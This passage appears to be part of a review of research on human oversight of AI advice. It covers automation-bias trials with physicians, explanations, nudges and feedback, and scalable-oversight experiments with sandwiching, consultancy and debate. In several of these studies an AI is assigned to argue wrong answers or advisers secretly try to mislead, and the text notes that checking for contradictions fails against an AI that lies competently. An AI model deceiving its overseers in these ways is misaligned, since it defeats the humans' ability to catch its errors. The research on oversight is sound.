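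Training in the weaknesses of AI does not necessarily prevent such errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical news service. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

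Physicians given error-free advice scored an average of 84.9 per cent for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. These averages cover all six cases, three of which had unaltered advice. If the two groups did equally well on those three, each piece of wrong advice lowered the average score on its case by about 28 points. Wrong advice therefore still affected physicians who had taken the course, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether they would have done even worse without it.

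People may be almost as vulnerable to wrong advice from other people as to wrong advice from AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice lowered their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. Part of what researchers call automation bias may be a general willingness to accept advice from any source that seems competent.

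### Failing to learn from the results

In these experiments, the physicians had to judge each recommendation on its own merits. Reliabilists think the overseer should instead look at how the system's past recommendations turned out. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians that kind of evidence, and the physicians made little use of it.

The physicians treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered. The classification was useless because the chance of recovery was the same in both groups. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

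In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, the drug worked. In the second, with 118 others, it did nothing.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Chance of recovery without it | 20% | 70% |
| "High sensitivity" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
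| Effectiveness rating, "low sensitivity" | 51 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 0 |

Physicians who followed the classification also saw less evidence against it. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients untreated, too few for a useful comparison. But a shortage of untreated patients does not explain the second experiment, in which the average physician treated 11 "low sensitivity" patients and left 19 untreated. About eight of the treated patients and 13 of the untreated ones would have recovered. These rates are nearly equal, yet physicians still rated the drug at 47.

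People often credit a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway, even without AI. Being swayed by the classification is a separate mistake, and its effect is the gap of about 20 points between the two groups' ratings. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found similar results with members of the public when they did not present the classification as coming from an AI, so the physicians might have accepted the same labels from a human specialist.

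The physicians may also have had good reason to defer, because they knew nothing about the disease and were not told whether anybody had tested the classification. Vinas and colleagues accept that the experiments cannot fully separate bias from sensible deference, but argue that the physicians' ratings of the drug should still have reflected the recoveries they had seen. The participants also described themselves as doctors on an online survey platform, so some may not have been doctors.

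### Rejecting good advice

When a system is usually right, under-reliance can do as much damage as following a broken one. The radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues gave a wrong rating about one time in five even when the correct one was on the screen. In the hotel-review experiment, people would have scored four percentage points higher by accepting every AI recommendation.

The gap between the AI alone and people using it was wider in a trial by Goh and colleagues, which the review by Sánchez includes. Fifty physicians worked through complex written cases, and half of the physicians had access to GPT-4, a language model from 2023. The median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

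The trial did not establish why physicians gained so little from a model that did much better than they did. They may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, which would be under-reliance. They may also have asked the model poor questions and never seen its best answers. These problems would need different remedies, because training physicians to ask better questions would not help those who ignore good answers.

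Sánchez contrasts this trial with a colonoscopy trial in which an AI system marked possible growths on live video. The system raised the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. A doctor can check a mark by looking at the spot, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez suggests that this is why the AI helped in the colonoscopy trial and not in the other, though nobody has tested this explanation directly.

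### An experiment in which people improved on the AI

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case of people improving the results of a capable system. In a classroom experiment, 69 participants played a game about managing the stock of a single product. Each period, they chose how much to order, earning money on sales and paying to store unsold stock. A standard formula from operations research recommended an order based on past demand. In some rounds, a language model also used the product description, the dates and the formula's recommendation to propose its own order, with an explanation.

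| Who decided | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Language model, using the formula | 0.482 |
| Person, advised by the formula | 0.466 |
| Person, advised by the formula and the language model | 0.534 |
| Language model, with guidance from a person every four periods | 0.464 |

The scores measure profit on a common scale. People with both kinds of advice scored higher than both the language model and people who had only the formula. Averaged over the three products in the game, they did about 10 per cent better than the best alternative. This is not strictly synergy as defined earlier, because nobody played without advice.

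An average like this can be misleading. If weak players copy the language model and strong players ignore it, the group's average may beat both the model and the average unaided player, even though no individual did better than both the model and their own unaided play. Baek and colleagues estimated that at least 30 to 60 per cent of participants, depending on the product, did beat both.

Their method compares the distributions of scores. If 80 per cent of people would score at most 0.5 by taking the better of their own result and the model's, but only 20 per cent score that low when they work with the model, at least 60 per cent must have gained from working with it. Because the estimate can never be negative and there were only about 21 people for each arrangement and product, chance alone could often produce an estimate of 10 to 20 per cent. The figure of 60 per cent for one product is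 therefore convincing, but the figures of 30 and 36 per cent for the others are much less so. The average individual gain was also clearly positive for only one of the three products.

People might have done well here for several reasons. They were about as good as the language model, scoring 0.466 to its 0.482, whereas in many experiments the AI is far ahead. They could also see things that the model sometimes missed. For instance, some orders never arrived, but the formula kept counting them as stock in transit, and the model did not always account for this. Participants responded by ordering more. They also reacted to sudden jumps in demand and cut their orders for blazers in summer.

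The form of the decision may also have mattered. A participant who thought an order of 100 was too low could raise it to 120, while a physician who doubts a diagnosis of "normal" can only keep or reverse it. Participants also saw the result of every order. Feedback cannot be the whole explanation, since the physicians studied by Vinas and colleagues had it too, but a missing delivery is easier to notice than a similarity between two recovery rates across 60 patients.

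Baek and colleagues did not vary these features one at a time, so their experiment cannot show which of them made the difference. The person's role did matter, since participants who could only send the language model guidance every four periods did no better than the model alone. A better model or more frequent guidance might change that result.

### What planted errors and short sessions leave open

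Researchers plant errors because real ones are scarce. If a system is right 99 per cent of the time, a radiologist has to read about 1,200 images to see 12 wrong suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues put 12 in 40 images. Inspectors tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so people may catch a larger share in an experiment than they would at work. On the other hand, a clinic might soon stop using a system that was wrong on 30 per cent of images, and radiologists would have time to learn the weaknesses of the system they use at work.

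The mix of cases is often artificial as well. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, studied radiologists reading mammograms from a group of women, half of whom had cancer. In real screening, the figure is closer to one in 200. A radiologist who expects half of the women to have cancer will read each mammogram differently.

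Planted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones. A researcher can attach a wrong label to a clear image, whereas a real system is more likely to fail on an unusual or ambiguous case, where the reviewer may struggle too. In the heart-sound experiment, errors may instead have been harder to catch than in a clinic, because participants knew only the patient's age group and sex and where on the chest the recording came from. A doctor in a clinic can examine the patient or order another test, although she may also be tired and short of time.

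None of these sessions lasted long enough to show what happens over months. The heart-sound system went from 90 per cent accuracy to zero within 40 recordings. A real fault might reduce accuracy from 96 to 90 per cent and last for a year. A doctor would then encounter about ten errors in 100 cases instead of four, and she would not know which of her disagreements with the system were due to its errors. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed to detect such changes, because they can monitor results across many patients.

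Trials with real patients do not rely on planted errors, but they usually measure the overall results of using AI rather than how well people catch its mistakes. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial, MASAI, that assigned more than 105,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and AI support reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent. These figures are good evidence that screening with AI support worked better overall, but they do not show how many of the AI's mistakes the radiologists caught or how many of its correct warnings they dismissed.

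## Experiments on explanations, forced reflection and other ways of presenting advice

Researchers have tried to help people catch more of an AI's wrong recommendations by changing what comes with a recommendation, when it appears or what form it takes. Much of this work is about explanations.

### Explanations

An explanation might list the inputs that most affected the recommendation, describe a change that would have led to a different one, or show similar past cases. An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to the reader, and faithful if it accurately represents how the system reached its answer. Suppose the summary of the budget plan says that diabetes screening lost a third of its money because fewer people attend. If a language model wrote that sentence from the finished table, and the optimiser actually cut screening to meet a staffing minimum elsewhere, the explanation is plausible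 but not faithful.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of explainable AI, or XAI, in tasks with a fixed set of answers. People who received AI advice with an explanation did better than people with no help (*g* = 0.52), but most of that gain came from the advice. Adding an explanation to the advice improved scores only slightly (*g* = 0.09), so the average person with an explanation would outscore about 54 per cent of people given advice alone. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

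Even this small estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear random assignment or participants dropped after assignment. The added effect of explanations was 0.05 in studies at low risk, 0.11 in studies with some concerns and 0.28 in studies at high risk. The effect in low-risk studies is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Only four studies were at high risk, and leaving them out reduces the overall effect to 0.07, with a confidence interval that just includes zero.

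Accuracy can also rise without people becoming better at judging advice. Suppose a system is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and its explanations persuade people to accept five more recommendations, chosen without regard to whether they are right. On average, four of the five will be right and one wrong, so accuracy rises by three percentage points. Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) raised this concern about earlier studies in which the AI was much more accurate than the people it advised.

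In a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, people used an AI's advice to classify the sentiment of texts and answer questions from a law school admission test. People who saw the AI's recommendations with explanations did better than either people or the AI alone, but so did people who saw only the recommendation and the AI's confidence in it. The explanations therefore had no clear benefit.

By contrast, a 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced overreliance. Participants used AI advice to solve mazes, and the explanation highlighted a path to the exit. Anyone could check whether the path crossed a wall, which took much less work than solving the maze.

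Fok and Weld argue that explanations help a person and an AI together outperform either alone only to the extent that they help the person verify the answer. They compare the highlighted path to a certificate, which is useful even if the AI found its answer some other way. They therefore consider faithfulness largely irrelevant for judging a single recommendation. That seems right if the question has a correct answer. But an official who wants to know whether the budget plan took pain relief into account needs a faithful account of the plan's objective, because a merely plausible one could hide that pain relief was left out.

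Fok and Weld's evidence is a table of 29 tasks from published studies. In all five tasks where they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people with AI did better than people or AI alone. In the other 24, explanations never clearly produced this result. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves when the results were already public, which weakens this evidence. They point out that few tasks resemble a maze. If an AI predicts that a defendant will commit another crime, listing his age and past convictions cannot establish whether he will.

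Explanations that only point to inputs may be least helpful on hard tasks, where people most need help. Zhang's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, describes an experiment in which 200 people read short biographies and chose each subject's profession with AI advice. Explanations reduced overreliance on the AI when the biographies were easy, but they became less effective as the biographies got harder, and they tended to increase overreliance on the hardest ones. This fits the verification dilemma, since a reader who has no idea of the answer can't tell whether the AI relied on the right words.

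### Answering or waiting before seeing the advice

Another remedy, called cognitive forcing, makes people think before they can rely on the AI. They may have to enter their own answer before seeing the recommendation, or wait for the system to show it. Buçinca and colleagues tested both designs in 2021 with questions about nutrition. According to Zhang, such designs can reduce overreliance, but people dislike them.

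Answering first didn't help people reject wrong recommendations in the heart-sound study, though it might work for meals.

People who answer before seeing the AI's advice form an independent opinion, but they get no new evidence about whether to keep it when the AI disagrees. Suppose a physician thinks she is right 75 per cent of the time and believes the claim that the system is right 96 per cent of the time. If their errors are unrelated, she should expect the system to be right in 89 per cent of their disagreements, so it is reasonable for her to switch. In the last block of the heart-sound experiment, a physician who reasoned this way would have switched to the wrong answer every time her first answer was right. People answering questions about food may be more confident in their own knowledge and so have less reason to switch. This explanation is speculative, but researchers could test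 it by telling different groups that the same system has different levels of accuracy.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, also found no overall benefit from answering first. They gave 70 American physicians written cases and a version of GPT-4 with instructions for working with doctors. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 per cent, and those who answered first scored 82 per cent after seeing it, a difference that could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, those who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

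One possible reason is that the AI copied the physicians. Those who answered first pasted their answers into the system, which was instructed to analyse the case independently. In a sample of cases, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's analysis 48 per cent of the time when the physician had answered first, but only 3 per cent of the time when the AI had gone first. Copying can't explain the heart-sound result, because the researchers in that study had fixed the recommendations in advance. But since a second opinion is worth less if it repeats the first, a hospital that makes physicians answer first should keep their answers from the AI until it has given its own.

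### Warnings about accuracy

A nudge changes how people see a choice without restricting what they can choose. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested one with 72 physicians trained in using AI. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors in three of the recommendations.

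Half of the physicians also received a nudge, which consisted of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a coloured signal for each recommendation, based on how confident three language models were that the recommendation was right. According to the trial's registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the signal was red if the models' average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100 per cent, and orange in between. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 85 per cent and the models gave ratings of 90, 80 and 70 per cent, the signal would be red because the average rating is 80 per cent.

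Qazi and colleagues report that physicians who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, it would average about 15 points on each of them. In the group's 2025 trial, wrong advice lowered scores by roughly 28 points per case, so the nudge might undo about half of that loss. This comparison is rough because the trials used different physicians and versions of ChatGPT.

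The trial tested both parts of the nudge together, so it isn't clear which one helped. The accuracy figure was a reminder that the AI makes mistakes, while the colours, based on three other models, showed physicians which recommendations to distrust. The gain may have come from this second opinion rather than from physicians taking greater care.

The signal may also work less well outside the trial. One of the three models that rated the recommendations was GPT-5.1, the model that physicians were consulting. It could recognise errors that researchers had inserted, but it might rate a mistake of its own favourably, and the other two models might share that mistake. A green signal would then make the physician more likely to accept the mistake.

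### Learning from outcomes

People might judge advice better if they learned afterwards whether it was right. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in the 74 studies that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed in 2024. The typical study had one session of about 30 tasks, without practice or feedback. Only ten studies included an experiment that showed participants the right answer after each task.

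The reanalysis compares people using AI with the better of the two working alone, so a positive number means synergy.

| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Studies in which the AI gave explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

The brackets give 95 per cent credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals. Both intervals for studies with feedback include zero, so synergy in those studies remains uncertain. The evidence is clearer for a gap of about 0.6 between explanations with feedback and explanations without it. In studies without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference.

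Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. For example, suppose an AI that names birds highlights the part of each picture it relied on. After seeing several of its answers corrected, a person could notice that the AI is usually wrong when it highlights the branch instead of the bird, and then use the highlighting to spot errors. The highlighting would have been little help on the first picture, before she had any feedback.

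The main weakness of this evidence is that none of the 74 studies assigned feedback at random, so researchers may have given it mainly in tasks that were easier to learn. The estimate for explanations with feedback is also based on only 24 results. Physicians in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues still believed a useless classification even though they saw every patient's outcome. Feedback probably helps most when the AI's errors follow a pattern that people can see.

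Feedback outside the laboratory may also be late or incomplete. A bank learns whether its borrowers repay, but never learns whether the applicants it turned away would have. A loan officer can therefore discover that the AI approves too many risky applicants, but not that it rejects too many good ones.

### Evidence and support instead of a verdict

In Tim Miller's proposal for "evaluative AI", the person chooses which hypotheses to consider, and the system presents evidence for and against each instead of making a recommendation. A physician who suspects pneumonia might learn that the patient's fever supports the diagnosis and that a clear X-ray counts against it. She can check both in the patient's file and must still reach a conclusion herself. Zhang describes the proposal as a position paper with no implemented system or experiments.

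Everett and colleagues tested a system with a similar feature. After the physician and the AI had each analysed a case, the system could list their diagnoses together, with the evidence for and against each. Physicians using only conventional resources averaged 75 per cent, and those using the system scored 7 to 10 points higher. The earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, which used the same cases, found no significant gain from ordinary GPT-4.

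The difference between the trials is only weak evidence that listing evidence on both sides helps, because the new system also gave its own ranking of diagnoses and its users had more experience with AI. Only 8 per cent had never used generative AI, compared with 32 per cent in the earlier trial. Neither trial included deliberate errors in the advice, so they can't show whether the list helps people reject wrong diagnoses. A system could also mislead people by choosing which evidence to show, even if every item were true.

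Zhang proposes supporting people while they reason instead of giving them a result to review at the end. He developed this approach with airline pilots, who sometimes have to divert to another airport because of bad weather, a technical fault or a medical emergency. Pilots told him that constantly questioning whether a recommendation was right would be a burden. They found it harder to gather information from many sources than to choose an airport once they had it.

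Zhang and his colleagues then tested four versions of a diversion assistant with 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator:

- The plain version showed data about nearby airports.
- The recommendation version ranked airports when an emergency occurred.
- The continuous version pointed out problems at nearby airports throughout the flight, such as a storm on the route.
- The combined version gave these hints during normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

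In one scenario, the AI rated Hanover as the best airport because it didn't account for heavy traffic there. Significantly more pilots chose Hanover with the recommendation version than with the plain version, which gave no AI advice. Pilots with the continuous or combined version chose it less often than those with recommendations alone, but more often than those with the plain version. Hints therefore caused less overreliance than recommendations.

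Recommendations didn't save time compared with continuous hints either, because pilots spent the time they gained reviewing the recommendations. In another scenario, pilots with the combined version decided faster. The hints had helped them form a plan before the emergency, and the recommendation then confirmed it. These results justify further testing but don't prove that the approach works, because they come from about eight pilots per version and a single scenario with a trap.

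### Lists with a guaranteed hit rate

A system can also use a method called conformal prediction to give a short list of possible answers that includes the right one at least, say, 80 per cent of the time. Suppose a hospital takes nine past patients with known diagnoses and records the probability that the system gave to each correct diagnosis. In descending order, the figures are 90, 80, 75, 60, 55, 40, 30, 20 and 5 per cent. The eighth is 20 per cent, so the system will list every diagnosis it gives a probability of at least 20 per cent.

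| Possible diagnosis for a new patient | System's probability | On the list? |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 50% | Yes |
| Heart failure | 27% | Yes |
| Blood clot in the lung | 18% | No |
| Asthma | 5% | No |

The new patient also has a correct diagnosis that nobody knows yet. If she comes from the same population as the other nine, the system's probability for that diagnosis is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten patients. The list misses the diagnosis only if that probability ranks ninth or tenth, which happens two times in ten. This holds even if the system's probabilities are inaccurate, although a poor system will tend to produce longer lists. The 80 per cent hit rate is an average over possible groups of past patients, so a real hospital would use hundreds of patients to get reliably close to it.

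Eleni Straitouri and colleagues propose requiring people to choose from the AI's list of possible answers. People's accuracy then equals the hit rate (how often the list contains the right answer) multiplied by how often they pick the right answer when it is listed. A higher hit rate requires longer lists, which make the choice harder, so the best hit rate may be neither the lowest nor the highest.

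| Hit rate of the list | Right choice when the answer is listed | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 72% |
| 95% | 80% | 76% |
| 99% | 70% | 69.3% |

In experiments by Straitouri and colleagues, people who had to choose from the AI's list of answers did better than people who could also choose an answer outside it. But the restriction prevents people from rejecting the whole list. A list with a hit rate of 95 per cent omits the correct diagnosis for one patient in 20, and a physician who notices the omission cannot choose a diagnosis outside the list.

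The guarantee is also an average over patients. If 90 of 100 patients have common diseases and the list is right for 86 per cent of them, it can be right for only 26 per cent of the ten patients with rare diseases and still reach 80 per cent overall. The guarantee no longer holds if the patients change or the system breaks down, as in the last block of the heart-sound experiment. The budget official couldn't use such a list, because she has no past budgets for which anyone knows the right answer.

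### Means of checking and appeals for care

People can check an answer if they are shown a path through a maze or evidence that they can look up in a patient's file. Feedback lets them check the system, provided that the system's errors follow a visible pattern. The coloured signals show physicians where to look, and a conformal list leaves fewer answers to compare, but in both cases people still need evidence of their own to find the right answer.

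Making people wait, having them answer before seeing the AI's advice, or giving them a general warning about its accuracy adds no evidence about the case. These measures can help only if people already know enough to spot the error but would not otherwise have used that knowledge. An explanation that lists the most important inputs may not even make people more careful, because it can make a wrong answer more convincing.

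If the budget official had to wait an hour before signing, she might reread the table and notice that one hospital's dialysis funding had doubled. But the wait would not make her more likely to discover that 20 estimates of health gained were based on faulty patient records, unless somebody gave her the original files.

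## Experiments with judges who know less than the AI

Evidence helps an overseer catch errors only if she can interpret it. An official with no legal training can read the whole contract and still depend on the AI to tell her what a clause means. Researchers on scalable oversight recreate this situation by giving people questions they can't reliably answer alone, along with an AI system that can usually answer them.

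### Sandwiching

The standard design, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, is called sandwiching. It involves a non-expert, an expert, and an AI system that can do the task but may not do it as people intend. The non-expert questions the AI and settles on an answer without the expert's help. The expert, or an answer key, then scores that answer. If the non-expert does well, the same way of questioning an AI might also work on problems that no expert can solve.

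In an early test in 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues had participants chat with a language model about factual exam questions and reading passages. On both tasks, people using the model did better than people alone or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues thought that participants' methods, such as asking for specific facts and cross-examining the model, had helped.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and suggested a simpler explanation for part of the gain. Participants may have answered the questions they already knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. On the exam questions, participants who got the right answer had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, while those who got a wrong one had sent 5.6. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

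An invented example shows how this could produce synergy. Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each, and a person knows 30 answers and guesses the others, so she gets about 47 right alone. The model gets 65 right, including 20 of the 30 she knows. If she answers the 30 she knows and copies the model on the other 70, she gets 75 right. She beats the model without catching any of its errors on questions she couldn't already answer. Her advantage would disappear with a newer model that answered all 30 correctly.

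The message counts are only indirect evidence for this explanation. People probably send more messages about hard questions, which would produce the same pattern even if their questioning helped. Recchia and colleagues also found no link between the number of messages and accuracy on the reading passages, where people with the model had also been more accurate than the model alone.

### Two tests with unfamiliar questions

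Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies with questions that few participants could answer from their own knowledge. The topics were contract law, the law of evidence, medicine or surgery, and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. The AI's own answer was right exactly 75 per cent of the time, and participants knew it was usually but not always right.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, chatting with the AI for as long as they liked. Half first read two arguments by the AI, one for each possible answer. In the second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. They read the AI's answer and its reasons, then spent about 20 minutes per question searching the web. Half also received a list the AI wrote of things to look up to check its answer.

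| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% | 75% |
| People with the AI | 69% | 74% |
| People with the AI and the extra help | 73% | 73% |

The extra help did not significantly change overall accuracy in either study, and neither group did better than the AI alone. A freelancer who copied every one of the AI's answers would have scored 75 per cent and saved about 16 hours of research.

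The first study did produce augmentation, since people were right 55 per cent of the time before they consulted the AI and 71 per cent afterwards. They still did worse than the AI's original answers, which were right 75 per cent of the time, because they corrected too few of its errors to make up for the right answers they missed. The AI was originally wrong on one of each participant's four questions, or 192 in all, and participants answered 72 of these correctly (37.5 per cent). Given their overall accuracy, they must also have missed the right answer on about 18 per cent of the questions that the AI had got right. The first rate is about 2.1 times the second, and it has to be more than 3 times the second for people to outperform a system that is right 75 per cent of the time.

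People who had read arguments for both answers did better when the AI was wrong, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison. In 20 of the 72 successes, the AI itself argued for the right answer during the chat. In another 40, participants got the AI to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from what it told them, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would fail against a system that lied competently or held consistent but false beliefs.

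Web research had a worse effect in the second study, where people became more confident in the AI's answers after searching online, even when those answers were wrong. This also happened in the second wave of 39 participants, who earned a $15 bonus for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people trusted the conclusion more whenever they confirmed any of the claims behind it. For example, if a wrong answer rests on five claims and four are true, someone who checks two at random will find both true 60 per cent of the time, and may then feel reassured.

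The AI's list of things to look up could encourage this. For one question, participants had to choose between two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." One item on the list was to check whether the opening words meant "At the funeral, I". Both translations began with the same words, so this check could not show which was correct. Experts thought only about 40 per cent of the items on these lists were likely to help a non-expert.

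Ten other people did the same research without seeing the AI's answers and averaged 73 per cent. Their scores varied far more, with a standard deviation of 12 points against 4 for people who saw only the AI's answer. Two of the ten scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than any of the 106 people in the main study. The AI's answers may have raised the weakest participants towards 75 per cent and held back the best. But this group was small, and the researchers did not assign people to it at random.

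### Why consultancy is an easy benchmark

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge may question it. The researchers choose which answer the system defends, and half the time they choose the wrong one.

In ordinary consultancy, the AI is assigned the right answer to defend only half the time, so a judge who always believes it is right 50 per cent of the time, however much the AI knows. In open consultancy, the AI chooses which answer to defend. With the AI in the studies by Recchia and colleagues, a judge who always believed it would then be right 75 per cent of the time. A judge who believed the AI 80 per cent of the time, whether or not it was right, would be right 50 per cent of the time in ordinary consultancy and 65 per cent of the time in open consultancy with this AI. A debate that made her right 60 per cent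 of the time would therefore do better than ordinary consultancy but worse than open consultancy.

Making the consultant lie half the time gives researchers as many wrong answers as right ones, so they can measure how judges deal with each. But an organisation choosing how to use a system that is usually right needs to know whether debate gives better results than taking the system's advice. In 2025 Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a leading AI model in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy.

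Earlier debate experiments had mixed results. Michael and colleagues (2023) let debaters quote from a passage that the judge could not read. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy when the debaters were skilled people, but not when they were copies of GPT-4. Khan and colleagues (2024) used a similar design with language models as debaters. Debate helped both human judges and weaker AI judges, and more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. More persuasive single consultants made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weak language models as judges on many kinds of task. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Some of the earlier gains may therefore have come from debaters quoting evidence that the judge lacked, rather than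 from the judge weighing arguments better.

A harsher version of the test uses chess, with dishonest advisers who can outnumber the honest ones. In informal games that users of the forum LessWrong organised in 2023, a weak player chose moves on the advice of stronger players, some of whom were secretly trying to make the weak player lose. A chess program can later score every move, so people can check the advice without relying on the advisers. But there were too few games to estimate how often honest advice prevails.

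### Debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports the most detailed recent test with human judges. It analyses the judgements of 507 people in five experiments on ten scientific and technical topics, such as quantum computers and images of black holes. Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and the consultant.

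Each judge first chose between two general statements, for instance that people have or have not built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the judges held the false belief. Judges then chose between two more specific statements and rated their confidence. In the aircraft example, one was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, constraining an existing market, and the other was that the country paid for research and then decided such flights were not viable. Judges then read a debate between the two positions, with three turns of up to 100 words per side, and chose again.

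| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, judges with the true general belief (47) | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, judges with the false general belief (45) | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate, all judges (92) | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy, all judges (80) | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, confidence-weighted vote of three judges (72 groups) | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gain under debate, from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, was statistically significant. Nineteen judges switched from the wrong statement to the right one and only four switched the other way, so they were not simply guessing again. Under consultancy, 16 switched to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one. Consultancy nevertheless raised average confidence more, from 57 to 73 out of 100, while debate raised it from 58 to 68.

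In another experiment, 89 judges read a debate and then answered a question on a related subject. They were right 58.4 per cent of the time, which is not significantly better than chance. It therefore remains uncertain whether the debate corrected their general beliefs, which should have improved their answers to related questions.

### How far 57.6 per cent is from reliable oversight

Random guessing would have been right half the time, and the judges began well below that. Their final accuracy after debate was 57.6 per cent, but with 92 judges the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 47 to 67 per cent. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the debates improved these judges' answers, but weak evidence that people who read such debates will do better than guessing. Final accuracy after consultancy was 48.8 per cent, and the difference between the two methods could easily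 be due to chance.

Combining the judgements of several people improved accuracy. After the experiment, Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate. A simple majority vote was right in 62.5 per cent of the groups. Giving more weight to confident judges raised this to 65.3 per cent, a difference of only two groups.

Using larger groups would not reliably solve the problem, because people who share a false belief tend to make the same mistake. If every judge were right 57.6 per cent of the time and their errors were unrelated, a majority of about 115 judges would be right 95 per cent of the time. But judges with the false general belief were right less than half the time even after the debate, so adding more of them would make the majority less accurate. In the simple votes, groups in which most members began with the true belief were right 83.3 per cent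 of the time, compared with 41.7 per cent for groups in which most began with the false belief.

Another option is to act only on confident judgements. Among judges who reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100 after a debate, only 75 per cent were right. Just 28 per cent of judges were that confident, so an official who approved contracts on this basis would need another way to decide the remaining cases.

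Asking an AI directly would have produced more right answers. GPT-5.2, a model from OpenAI, chose the right statement 84.9 per cent of the time before it saw any debate. An organisation that relied on human verdicts like these would therefore lose a lot of accuracy if the AI were honest. Debate could still be useful, because it is meant for cases in which nobody can assume that the AI will answer honestly.

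Real oversight may be even harder. The questions called for specialised facts, but judges only had to choose between two short statements, whereas the budget official has to judge a plan with 400 parts. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them.

In a separate experiment, discussion did not make human judges more accurate. People who had read a debate were right 63.0 per cent of the time before talking it over in small groups and 62.2 per cent afterwards. Deliberation could even do harm when the judges were AI systems. Carro and colleagues told some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a true general belief and others a false one, and put them in panels of three. A judge who was the only one on its panel with the true belief gave up the right answer more often (25.8 per cent) than a judge who was the only one with the false belief adopted it (17.7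 per cent). However, panels of seven different AI judges improved from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent when they deliberated.

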